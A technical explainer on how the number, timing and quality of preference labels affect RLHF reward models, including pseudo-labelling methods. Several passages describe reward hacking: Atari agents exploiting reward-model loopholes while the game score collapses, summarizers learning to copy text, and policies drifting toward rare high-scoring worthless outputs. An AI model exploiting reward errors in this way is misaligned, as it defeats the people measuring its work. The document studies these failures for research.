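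Testing on 1,024 texts gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, far too small to explain why the Reddit policy trained on twice as many labels lost 60 to 40. But training runs with identical settings can also turn out quite differently, and the team could not afford several human-labelled runs per setting. The table has only one run at each label count, so it can't show the effect of doubling the labels.

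A more serious problem was that the labels rewarded copying. The policies trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred the Reddit policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts, but they preferred the post's first three sentences to the policy's summary for 55% of posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. On four-way Reddit comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with the labelers 46% of the time. More labels from the same people would probably have taught the policies the same preference for copying more precisely.

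A year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected a similar number of labels, about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, but produced very different policies, which did not simply copy text from the posts. After correction for length, people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. The team had trained its labelers carefully and monitored their agreement with the researchers. It also used larger models that had first been trained on human-written summaries, so the difference can't be attributed to better labels alone.

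Stiennon and colleagues also studied overoptimization, using human raters instead of a gold model. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, labelers liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted they would keep improving, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Because the team didn't vary the number of labels, the experiment confirms the shape of the curve but doesn't measure how the number of labels shifts its peak.

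### Labels gathered once or during training

In the last row of the table above, both policies were trained with 60,000 labels. For the first, people labelled only the original model's summaries, before training began. For the second, they kept labelling the current policy's summaries during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. The second policy did better on both datasets, though some of its lead could be due to differences between runs. On the style tasks, labelling during training rather than before it made no difference.

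When labels are collected matters because optimization can make rare outputs common. Suppose a trick that fools the reward model appears in one in 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs. A set of 5,000 comparisons, which has 10,000 outputs, then contains the trick about once, too little to learn from. If training raises the trick's frequency to one half, 100 comparisons of new outputs contain it about 100 times. Labels collected late in training therefore cover the errors the policy is exploiting then, without anyone having to predict them.

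When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, agents learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. From its first step, the new agent used a reward model trained on all 6,800 labels, whereas the original agent had begun with one trained on 500. But the new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. The labels had corrected the original agent's exploits as they arose, but a new agent can find different ones. The team found lasting exploitation only when labelling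 had stopped.

Labelling throughout training causes practical problems. Ziegler and colleagues found that a bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training could halt the whole process, and that they often noticed bad labellers only after the reward model had learned from them. They recommended working in batches: collecting labels, training the reward model, training the policy, then labelling the new policy's outputs. Stiennon's team, Anthropic and Meta all adopted batches.

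Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week, then had crowdworkers label the new policy's replies. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policies well above those trained on the fixed dataset. The new conversations also included many more high-quality replies, which were scarce in the earlier data. Because the weekly updates also enlarged the dataset, the team ran another comparison with the number of labels held fixed, which supported the same conclusion.

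*LIONs* (2024) compares two ways of adding preference labels in DPO: using more of a fixed dataset, or labeling the policy's own outputs. Training on 100,000 comparisons from a fixed dataset instead of 10,000 raised the policy's score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard from 12.7 to 14.9. Training the 10,000-comparison policy for one more round, on 10,000 pairs of its own outputs, worked about as well as using all 100,000. However, a reward model labeled the new pairs, and the count excludes the human or AI labels used to train that model.

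### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Training a policy for every reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much this reveals about the policy. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with a different share of labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. They optimized a policy against each proxy and measured its gold reward as a share of what the same training achieves on the gold reward itself:

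share of attainable gain = (proxy-trained policy − starting policy) / (gold-trained policy − starting policy).

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. A straight-line fit on accuracy accounts for 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

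One can work out what accuracy ought to predict if the proxy's only errors are independent, normally distributed noise, as in the simple case that Gao and colleagues analysed. Wen and colleagues computed the relationship numerically, but for best-of-n it reduces to a short formula. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold scores. The proxy ranks a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and best-of-n achieves a share ρ of the attainable gain. A proxy with accuracy a therefore achieves

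share of attainable gain = sin(π(a − ½)).

| Accuracy | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the exact gold reward, not with noisy labels. If doubling the labels raises accuracy from 70% to 71%, as in the early accuracy curves, the policy's share of the gain rises from 59% to 61%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% would add about one percentage point to that share.

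Several of the 90 pairings fell far from this prediction. Gold reward hardly declined as n grew when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but it declined for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were reversed. Independent noise cannot cause a decline, so some proxies made errors of another kind, which their overall accuracy did not reveal.

How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test pairs. For best-of-n, Wen and colleagues found the highest correlations with pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, which pushes the policy further, pairs of a very good answer and a middling one were more informative. Accuracy on chat prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with best-of-n results on mathematics, compared with 0.61 for accuracy on mathematics prompts. Drawing the test answers from the policy's own starting model did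 not consistently improve the prediction, which is surprising given how much coverage matters in training.

The ten reward models shared a base model and most of their training labels but differed in label noise. A reward model trained on few labels may fail differently from one trained on many noisy labels. The gold model also came from the same family, which can hide errors they share.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) covers a much wider range of reward models, 113 in total. Its scores strongly predicted how well those models performed in best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning results were harder to predict because they depended on whether the reward model and the policy descended from the same base model. A developer who picks the top-ranked reward model can therefore get a worse policy than one who picks a lower-ranked model that shares the policy's base model.

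Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgement of the finished policies as the standard. They measured reward models on 12 metrics in 12 domains, using both human preferences and questions with checkable answers. They then trained policies with full RLHF and had users of a large public comparison platform judge the results. This avoids treating another reward model as the truth, but few groups can afford it.

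*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did, and suggests that moderate accuracy kept training steadier. Other reward models, chosen for high accuracy on each task, scored the finished language models, so the result is weaker evidence than human ratings would be. But higher accuracy can fail to produce a better policy in two well-understood ways.

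### Rare errors that a policy can find

Accuracy is an average, so a rare mistake barely lowers it. For example, a reward model might score ordinary answers correctly, all close to 1, but give a score of 2 to one worthless answer. If the starting policy writes that answer once in 1,000 tries, about 0.2% of random pairs include it, and the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8%. A test set would need about 1,500 pairs to have a 95% chance of including the answer, and a single error in that many pairs would not look like a problem.

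Best-of-16 would select the worthless answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would select it 63%. Idealized reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights outputs by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.5, the worthless answer appears in 0.7% of outputs. With the same nearly perfect reward model, weakening the penalty to β = 0.2 raises that share to 13%, and β = 0.1 raises it to 96%.

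Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that the optimized policy is guaranteed to be good if the reward model's average error is low enough. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which optimizing a reward model with that error can still produce a bad policy. The required accuracy depends on how rarely the outputs a policy might move to appear in the data. Penalties that keep the policy near its starting point do not remove the problem in general.

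In the example, 1,000 more labels on random pairs would include the worthless answer about twice. If the developer instead ran best-of-1,000 and had people judge 20 of the selected answers, about 13 would be the worthless one.

### Accurate rankings that train a policy slowly

Razin and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the reward model ranks everything correctly but its scores barely differ on the outputs that the policy usually gives. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy has one adjustable weight per response, and each training step changes that weight in proportion to

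response's probability × (response's score − average score).

*Reward variance* is the average squared distance between the scores of the current policy's outputs and their mean. If the variance is low, every common response scores close to the mean, so training changes its probability almost not at all. A rare response may score far above the mean, but its low probability keeps the change small too.

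Take a prompt with three possible responses and two reward models, whose scores must lie between −1 and 1:

| Response | True reward | Starting probability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 49.95% | −0.98 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 49.95% | −1 | −1 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 wrongly ranks B above A, so its accuracy is 67%. But the starting policy almost always outputs B or C, and model 1's rewards for these two differ by only 0.02. Model 1's reward variance is 0.004, compared with 1.0 for model 2.

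With exact gradient steps of the same size, the policy trained on model 2 soon gives B 90% of the time, and its average true reward rises from −0.25 to about 0.35. At that point, the policy trained on model 1 still splits its answers almost evenly between B and C. It needs more than 100 times as much training before A becomes its usual answer. If training continues that long, model 1 produces the better policy, because A's true reward is twice B's. With a realistic amount of training, model 2 produces the better policy even though it is less accurate.

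The result depends on the policy. If the starting policy gave A a third of the time, model 1's scores would vary widely and training on it would be fast. A benchmark that ignores the policy can't distinguish these cases. Best-of-n, however, uses only the order of the scores, so small gaps between them do no harm, and best-of-1,000 with model 1 would find A 63% of the time. This may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results.

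Dividing the scores by their typical spread, as Christiano and colleagues did, is a partial remedy because it enlarges the gap between B and C and speeds up training on model 1. But it also enlarges any errors in the reward model's scores for nearly equal answers, and with few labels, many of the small differences between those scores will be errors.

### What extra labels buy besides accuracy

If the size of the score gaps affects training, labels that indicate preference strength should improve policies even where they leave accuracy unchanged. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann and colleagues) tested this on three simulated robots and a driving task in which a car merges onto a highway. Each reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons. A program derived the preferences from the true reward and, for the ResponseRank models, also ranked the comparisons by strength.

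On the driving task, the ResponseRank and Bradley–Terry reward models had nearly the same accuracy (84.3% and 84.5%), but the policy trained with ResponseRank earned a higher average reward (12.1 versus 11.6). It also earned more at all three levels of noise added to the rewards behind the labels. At the highest level, the average rewards were 12.4 for ResponseRank and 11.2 for Bradley–Terry, although the reward models' accuracies were 71.4% and 71.2%. The paper attributes this advantage to ResponseRank's scores, which it says gave the policy a better-shaped reward to follow.

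The robot experiments gave much weaker evidence. With five runs per setting, most differences were within the margin of error. Without noise, ResponseRank was slightly more accurate on all three robots, but its policies did better on only two and worse on the third, a simulated walker. The information about preference strength was also far less noisy than anything people provide. On real language data, where annotators' response times were used to estimate preference strength, ResponseRank did worse than ordinary training on a general benchmark.

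The same paper has a striking result about ordinary labels. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on growing portions of MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The full training set had roughly 5,800 usable comparisons. Each model went through its data either two or three times:

| | Held-out MultiPref accuracy, 10% → 100% of the data | RewardBench 2 score, 10% → 100% of the data |
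|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 71.8% → 74.2% | 29.9% → 51.1% |
| Three passes | 71.0% → 70.9% | 33.2% → 52.6% |

With three passes over the training data, increasing the number of labels from 580 to 5,800 did not improve accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. But it raised the score on RewardBench 2, whose prompts and answers come from elsewhere, by 19 points, a gain that validation accuracy alone would have missed. Overfitting explains part of the lack of improvement on held-out pairs, since accuracy did improve for models trained with two passes. The smaller subsets also came from fewer annotators, so some of the benefit of more labels may come from a wider range of annotators. The gain probably carries over to policies, since RewardBench 2 scores correlate with best-of-n performance, but the team did not train any language policies to check.

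Researchers can also use some of their labels to detect when optimization has gone too far. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first model and used the second only to monitor it. The two models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores rose more than the second's, so part of the apparent progress came from errors specific to the first half of the labels. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem.

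Training the reward model on half as many labels lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point, according to the accuracy curves. In return, the developer gets a signal for when to stop without paying for human evaluation of every intermediate policy. Like an ensemble, this check misses any error that both reward models share, so the developer still needs people to judge the policy's current outputs to catch those errors.

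## Trials of pseudo-labelling: when a model's own labels help and when they harm

A developer who can't afford more labels can still generate unlabelled pairs of outputs at almost no cost. Pseudo-labelling, also called self-training, uses the reward model's own predictions as labels for these pairs. The predictions contain no new information about what people prefer, because they follow from labels the developer already has. Any gain must come from the unlabelled outputs, which cover more of the range of outputs that the reward model will have to score. In some trials pseudo-labels helped as much as several times the original number of true labels would have, and in others they made the reward model worse.

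### The algorithm

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs.
2. Predict the winner of each unlabelled pair with this model, and record the prediction as if it were a label.
3. Keep the pseudo-labels to which the model gives a high probability, such as 80% or more, and discard the others.
4. Train again on the true labels and the remaining pseudo-labels, then return to step 2 with the new model.

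Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% threshold keeps pairs whose scores differ by at least 1.4 points, and a 99% threshold requires a difference of 4.6.

Step 2 rounds each prediction to a definite winner. Without rounding, training the same model further on its own predictions would change nothing, because the push on each pair is the label minus the predicted probability, and the two would be equal. Rounding 80% up to 100% creates a push of 0.2 towards greater confidence, whether or not the prediction is right.

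Suppose a developer has 1,000 correctly labelled pairs and 10,000 unlabelled pairs. A reward model trained on the labelled pairs is 75% accurate. It gives at least 80% probability to its prediction on 4,000 of the unlabelled pairs, and is right on 90% of these and 65% of the other 6,000.

| | Pseudo-labels kept | Wrong pseudo-labels | Correct share of the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 10,000 | 2,500 | 77% |
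| 80% threshold | 4,000 | 400 | 92% |

### Errors that average out and errors that grow

The effect of the 2,500 wrong labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. If they fall on pairs at random, the labels favor the better answer 75% of the time, which is 25 points above an even split, compared with 50 points if every label were correct. Detecting a margin half as large takes roughly four times as many labels, so the 10,000 pseudo-labels are worth about 2,500 true ones. By the same calculation, the 4,000 confident pseudo-labels are worth about 2,600. The threshold barely matters in this case, because the 6,000 weaker labels it removes also contain a little information.

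A model's errors are rarely random, though, because it tends to repeat a mistake on every pair with the same feature. Suppose the reward model has learned only that longer answers win, which is true of 75% of pairs. All 10,000 pseudo-labels then favour the longer answer. The 1,000 true labels include 250 exceptions, but these make up only 2.3% of the combined 11,000 labels. The retrained model is still 75% accurate, but it now gives the longer answer a 98% chance of winning instead of 75%.

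An 80% confidence threshold would have prevented this, because it would reject all of these pseudo-labels if the model were calibrated and 75% confident. A threshold doesn't help if the model is overconfident from the start, or if it is introduced after one round without a threshold, when every prediction would pass even a 95% cutoff.

Self-training can also correct a model's errors if its confident predictions are right for good reasons. For example, a reward model may have enough true labels to recognize arithmetic mistakes. If the unlabelled answers with such mistakes also tend to skip steps, a model retrained on the confident pseudo-labels can learn that skipped steps are a bad sign, and use this to judge pairs that contain no arithmetic. But if the answers with mistakes are also shorter, it may learn to penalize brevity instead.

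### Gains on simulated robots

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used pseudo-labels to train simulated robots to walk, run and handle objects. A program supplied the true labels from each task's hidden reward. The reward model then predicted labels for unlabelled pairs of clips from the agent's stored experience, using 10 to 100 pairs for each true label. Only predictions with a probability above 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task, counted as pseudo-labels.

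With 400 true labels, an agent trained with SURF learned to open a window as reliably as one trained directly on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method that SURF extends, needs about 2,500 labels to do this. SURF also trains on shortened copies of the clips, but pseudo-labels alone greatly improved performance on a walking task with 100 true labels. In tests on that task with 50 to 400 true labels, SURF helped at every level and most at 50 and 100. Of the four confidence thresholds tested for accepting pseudo-labels, the lowest, 95%, gave the worst results.

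Several conditions favoured pseudo-labels here. The true labels had no mistakes, and each one gave information about many other clips, as in the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues. The agent's current behaviour also kept receiving new true labels, which could correct an error before the pseudo-labels reinforced it. Human labels on language are noisier, and developers often collect them only once.

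### From 68.8 to 84.2 on RewardBench

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the four steps to language. Their method, SSRM, trains a preference model, which reads both answers together and predicts which one is preferred. They pooled eight public datasets with about 700,000 comparisons, some of them labelled by AI, and hid most of the labels. The confidence threshold was 80%. Each round started from the original language model, so only the pseudo-labels carried over between rounds.

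With Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, they kept one-sixteenth of the labels. "Chat Hard" is the part of RewardBench with deceptively attractive wrong answers:

| Training data | RewardBench average | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 43,750 true labels | 68.8% | 40.8% |
| The same, with pseudo-labels, round 1 | 79.0% | 52.9% |
| Round 2 | 82.8% | 64.0% |
| Round 3 | 84.2% | 59.2% |
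| 175,000 true labels | 83.7% | 59.2% |
| 700,000 true labels | 86.2% | 65.4% |

Three rounds of self-training thus helped about as much as quadrupling the number of true labels. They brought the model within two points of one trained on the full dataset, but training on a quarter of the labels nearly achieves that without any pseudo-labels. He et al. chose the smaller fraction for Llama3-8B because starting from a quarter would have left little room for improvement.

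Longer training may also explain part of the result. Each model went through its data once, and the number of pseudo-labels grew from about 51,000 in the first round to 308,000 in the third, so the final model trained on eight times as many examples as the model it started from. The SSRM experiments did not control for this, for example with repeated passes, as Gao and colleagues did.

The Chat Hard column is evidence that self-training does not always reinforce systematic errors. The first model did worse than guessing on this category, yet pseudo-labels raised its accuracy by 18 points. A smaller reward model, PairRM, improved even more on safety, from 39.8% to 84.1% accuracy in one round, without using any of the new dataset's labels. Since its own safety judgements were so poor, the improvement probably came from confident pseudo-labels on other kinds of pairs.

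Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, had more mixed results when it started with a quarter of the labels. Its average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% when it was trained on all the true labels. Its accuracy on reasoning fell from 51.6% to 41.4%, then rose to 68.1% in the second round. Its accuracy on Chat Hard stayed near 36% and was hardly higher with all the true labels, so that weakness came from the data or the model's size rather than the pseudo-labelling.

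He and colleagues also used the Gemma-2B reward models to label data for DPO. The policy trained on the self-trained model's labels scored 2.29 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 for the policy trained on labels from the reward model before self-training. Both policies were very weak, so this is limited evidence about policies good enough to use.

### Are the labels or the added answers responsible?

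*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents SSPO, which can pseudo-label ordinary fine-tuning data, where answers come singly rather than in pairs. SSPO scores each answer by the probability the policy assigns it, averaged over the answer's length. It uses the labelled pairs to estimate the score that best separates winners from losers, then labels unpaired answers above that score as winners and those below it as losers. Training begins with the true labels and gradually shifts weight to the pseudo-labels.

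A theorem in the paper guarantees with high probability that some score separates all the winners from all the losers, but only if the two groups' average scores are already very far apart. For 611 labelled pairs and a probability of 95%, the averages have to differ by about nine standard deviations. They differ by about one standard deviation in a reward model with normally distributed scores and 75% accuracy, so the theorem offers no assurance about pseudo-labels from a realistic model.

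In the main experiment, SSPO trained Mistral-7B on 611 labelled pairs, 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset, plus about 21,000 unpaired answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, with a correction for length. The policy's win rate of 26.7% beat every competing method in the main comparison, including those trained on ten times as many labels. But a further test compared SSPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same unpaired answers, which treats all of them as good:

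| Method | Win rate, 611 labels | Win rate, 6,113 labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on the unpaired answers | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SimPO plus fine-tuning on the unpaired answers | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Adding fine-tuning on the extra answers to DPO, without pseudo-labels, accounts for 9.5 of SSPO's 9.7-point lead over plain DPO. SSPO uses SimPO's loss on the labelled pairs, so SimPO with fine-tuning may be the closer comparison. Compared with that baseline, the pseudo-labels added 1.6 points with 611 preference labels and 2.7 with 6,113. Most of SSPO's gain therefore seems to come from imitating the extra answers.

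In an example from Lee and colleagues that fits this reading, the SSPO policy was asked how to sew on a button and wrote numbered steps, much like an answer about the same task in the unpaired data. On Llama3-8B with 611 labels, SSPO reached only 14.8%, about the same as the best competing method.

The team's toy test raises a different doubt. Each comparison was between two words, and the shorter one was always better. With ten true labels and 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO reached an accuracy of 0.841, against 0.762 for SimPO. When the researchers swapped half of the labels, SSPO still reached 0.757, which they interpret as robustness to noise.

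If five of ten labels favour short words and five favour long ones, the labels give no reason to prefer either. A score of 0.757 must reflect something else, such as a starting model that already assigns short words higher probability, or training settings chosen for their results on validation data. The score fell to 0.563 with 100 labels, half of them swapped. Whatever raised the score with ten labels may also have contributed to the result with correct labels, so the toy test is poor evidence that pseudo-labels recover human preferences.

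### Naive self-training and the best and worst of 64

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, found a case where self-training did harm. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on half of the comparisons of Reddit summaries, about 32,000, and then made new pseudo-labelled pairs in three ways. In the simplest, the policy generated two summaries for each post and the reward model labelled one as better. In the other two, the policy generated 64 summaries for each post, and the one the reward model ranked best was paired with either a random one or the one ranked worst. The method is named after the best-and-worst pairs.

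| Pseudo-labelled pairs added | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of best-of-64 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of 64 and a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rate is measured against the starting policy by a separate model trained on held-out human labels. Pairs of two samples from the policy's own outputs lowered both measures slightly, so better coverage alone did not produce a gain. Pairing the best and worst summaries improved both measures by about as much as adding the other 32,000 human comparisons, or more.

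Choosing the extremes makes the labels much more accurate if the model's errors are independent noise. In the normal model from the discussion of policy quality, a reward model with 75% accuracy mislabels a quarter of random pairs. But the scores of the best and worst of 64 responses differ by about 4.7 standard deviations, and more than 99% of these pairs have the right label. Pace and colleagues give a similar guarantee. If the model's predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then with enough samples a pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

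That condition excludes the rare, large errors that best-of-n tends to select. Correct labels are also not enough if the scores are biased. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an equally strong bonus for length, which is unrelated to quality. The model is again 75% accurate, and over 99% of its best-and-worst pairs again have the right winner, but the winner is also the longer answer in over 99% of them. A model trained on these pairs can fit them about equally well by rewarding length or quality, even though almost all the labels are correct.

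The researchers saw no sign of overoptimization with up to 64 samples. Two other features of their design may have helped. First, the model that assigned the pseudo-labels compared summaries in pairs and was already 72.5% accurate, the same as the final reward model. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from training on the labels of a better kind of model. Second, discarding the least confident pairs, or those with summaries the policy was unlikely to write, improved the result further.

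Repeating the process after policy training lowered accuracy on the human labels but improved the summaries that the reward model chose from the new policy's outputs. The human comparisons came from other policies, so accuracy on them understated the benefit of training on current outputs.

### Majority votes and collapse

In a line of work that began in 2025, some researchers train language models without any true labels. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the samples that match it. These pseudo-labels mark correctness rather than preference, so the evidence comes from a related setting.

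Training a model to agree with the majority of its own samples can first help and then stall. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. It is right 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 54%. The majority of seven samples is right 71% of the time on the first group and 29% of the time on the second. Rewarding agreement with the majority therefore pushes accuracy towards 100% on the first group and zero on the second. Overall accuracy stops rising at 70%, because all samples for a given question then agree and further votes cannot correct the remaining errors.

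Pseudo-labelling is harder for preferences than for mathematics. Wrong answers to a mathematical problem often differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even if only 40% of samples give it. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so if 40% of samples are right, the majority verdict is wrong. Training can also *collapse*, meaning the model's outputs become uniform and uninformative while its reward stays high. For example, if a judge always chose the first answer, its verdicts would always agree but would be right on only half the pairs.

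In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence as fragile, because they depend on the model being trained. They cite 2025 findings that such methods can overfit early to wrong pseudo-labels, and that votes can agree for the wrong reasons when the samples are highly correlated. They also tested majority voting directly on preferences, using *generative* reward models, which write a critique of two answers before giving a verdict.

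For an 8-billion-parameter model, majority voting raised the average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 71.7. Training on true labels raised it to 72.5. Voting raised the model's score on RewardBench by 3.7 points but lowered its score on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, by 4.6 points.

Their remedy, ConsistRM, adds the average of the model's current verdicts to the average of its earlier pseudo-labels, counting a vote for the first answer as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. If five of eight current verdicts favour the first answer, their average is +0.25. If three of four earlier pseudo-labels favour the second, their average is −0.5. The sum is −0.25, so the new pseudo-label favours the second answer. If the sum is zero, the pair contributes nothing. ConsistRM also gives a smaller reward to critiques that resemble the others for the same pair.

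ConsistRM averaged 73.5, higher than a model trained on true labels. Without the earlier verdicts, its average fell to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's. ConsistRM also made a 4-billion-parameter version less sensitive to the order of the answers. The share of RewardBench pairs this version judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, so it did not learn to always pick the first answer.

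Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used true labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's initial verdicts were correct, which left pairs that were difficult for the model. A developer without labels could not make this selection. The method's one-point lead over training on true labels is also small, given that they report no variation between runs.

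### Fixed labellers and filters

One way to limit how much a model's errors feed back into its labels is to keep the labelling model fixed while training another. West-of-N does this within each round. A fixed labeller can't drift, but it repeats its systematic errors on every pair. In SURF, the reward model labels new pairs as it trains, so an error can influence the next batch. SSRM is in between, because it uses a new labeller each round but restarts the model that learns from it.

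More elaborate filters have the same weakness. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model on a million true preference labels, then ran three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs. It labelled each pair by majority vote over several predictions and discarded low-confidence labels. A second model then wrote a rationale for the chosen label, and simple rules removed rationales that were too long, omitted the label or broke the required format.

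The second model receives the label and argues for it whether or not it is correct, so a persuasive rationale is weak evidence that the label is correct. The rules mainly catch malformed text. The finished 8-billion-parameter model beat ordinary score-based and generative reward models by 10.1 and 6.9 points, respectively, on the benchmark RM-Bench. That gain combines the benefits of written reasoning and pseudo-labels, and the method started with a million true labels, so the result provides little evidence of what pseudo-labels can do when labels are scarce.

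### A correction computed from true labels

True labels can reveal a systematic error that votes and confidence cannot. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, build this into the training loss for image generators. First, they pseudo-label every pair, including those that already have true labels. They then compute

average loss on all pseudo-labels + (average loss on true labels − average loss on pseudo-labels for the same pairs).

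The bracketed term estimates how much the pseudo-labels distort the loss. It is zero when the pseudo-labels are perfect, so the method makes full use of all the pairs, and it cancels the bias on average when they are biased.

In the earlier example of 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled pairs, 1,100 pairs might have one long answer and one short one. Of these, 100 have true labels, and people chose the long answer in 20 of them. The labelling model, trained on other data, picks the long answer every time. If the 100 true labels are pooled with 1,000 pseudo-labels, the long answer wins in 1,020 of the 1,100 pairs, or 93%. The correction starts from 100%, the rate at which the model picks the long answer across all 1,100 pairs, and subtracts 80 points, the gap between the model's rate and people's rate on the 100 pairs with both kinds of label. This gives 20%, the rate at which people chose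 the long answer. Because the estimate still depends on 100 true labels, its standard error is about 4 points.

Self-training undermines this correction if the labelling model has learned from the same true labels. In the extreme case where it has memorized them, it predicts all 100 labelled pairs correctly, so the correction is zero and the result is 93% again. Pham and colleagues point out this problem and therefore prefer a separate model as the labeller. A developer who wants to use self-training could instead train the labelling model on half of the true labels and compute the correction on the other half, but the labeller would be weaker.

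The experiments used 1,250 pairs with true labels and 3,750 other pairs. The table gives the PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the images, for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP is an older model that relates images to text. Its labels matched human ones on about half the pairs, as random guesses would.

| Labels | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
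| 1,250 true labels, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| With the policy's own pseudo-labels, DPO | 21.79 | 22.60 |
| With the policy's own pseudo-labels, DeDPO | 21.84 | 22.62 |
| With CLIP's labels, DPO | 21.46 | 22.50 |
| With CLIP's labels, DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 true labels, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |

CLIP's labels made plain DPO worse, and the correction removed the damage, as the theory predicts. But on SD 1.5 these nearly random labels also appeared to work better than 3,750 additional true ones. That is implausible, so differences of about 0.1 may be mostly chance or a side effect of training on more images. The policy's own pseudo-labels improved on the 1,250 true labels alone by even less, 0.03 to 0.08. The correction worked better with a stronger AI labeller, whose labels matched people's on about 80% of pairs.

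Adding more uncorrected labels from that AI labeller eventually hurt performance. With about 1,200 true labels, plain DPO did best with 8,000 AI labels and worse with 38,000 or 98,000, while the corrected version's performance stayed nearly level.

### Conditions for a gain

Pseudo-labels help most when the starting model is already fairly accurate. Pace and colleagues saw smaller gains on datasets where the original reward model was weaker, and He and colleagues warn that errors will spread if a model has too few true labels to begin with. The SSPO paper's comparison of SSRM with plain DPO gives a more direct view of this. The figures are length-corrected win rates for policies:

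| Starting model and data | True labels | DPO | SSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, general | 611 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Mistral-7B, general | 6,113 | 18.0% | 16.2% |
| Llama3-8B, general | 611 | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama3-8B, general | 6,113 | 13.0% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-based medical model | 1,093 | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-based medical model | 10,935 | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Llama3-based medical model | 1,093 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
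| Llama3-based medical model | 10,935 | 7.8% | 12.9% |

On the medical data, SSRM beat DPO on both models once there were about 11,000 true labels, but with 1,093 it hurt the Mistral-based model. On general data, it did worse than DPO on Mistral-7B and better on Llama3-8B at both label counts, so whether SSRM helps depends on more than the number of labels. The result also depends on the measure used. On MT-Bench, SSRM with 611 labels scored well below DPO on both general models (5.4 against 7.6 on Mistral-7B, and 6.2 against 8.0 on Llama3-8B). Lee and colleagues ran SSRM themselves to compare it with their own method, and may not have found its best settings.

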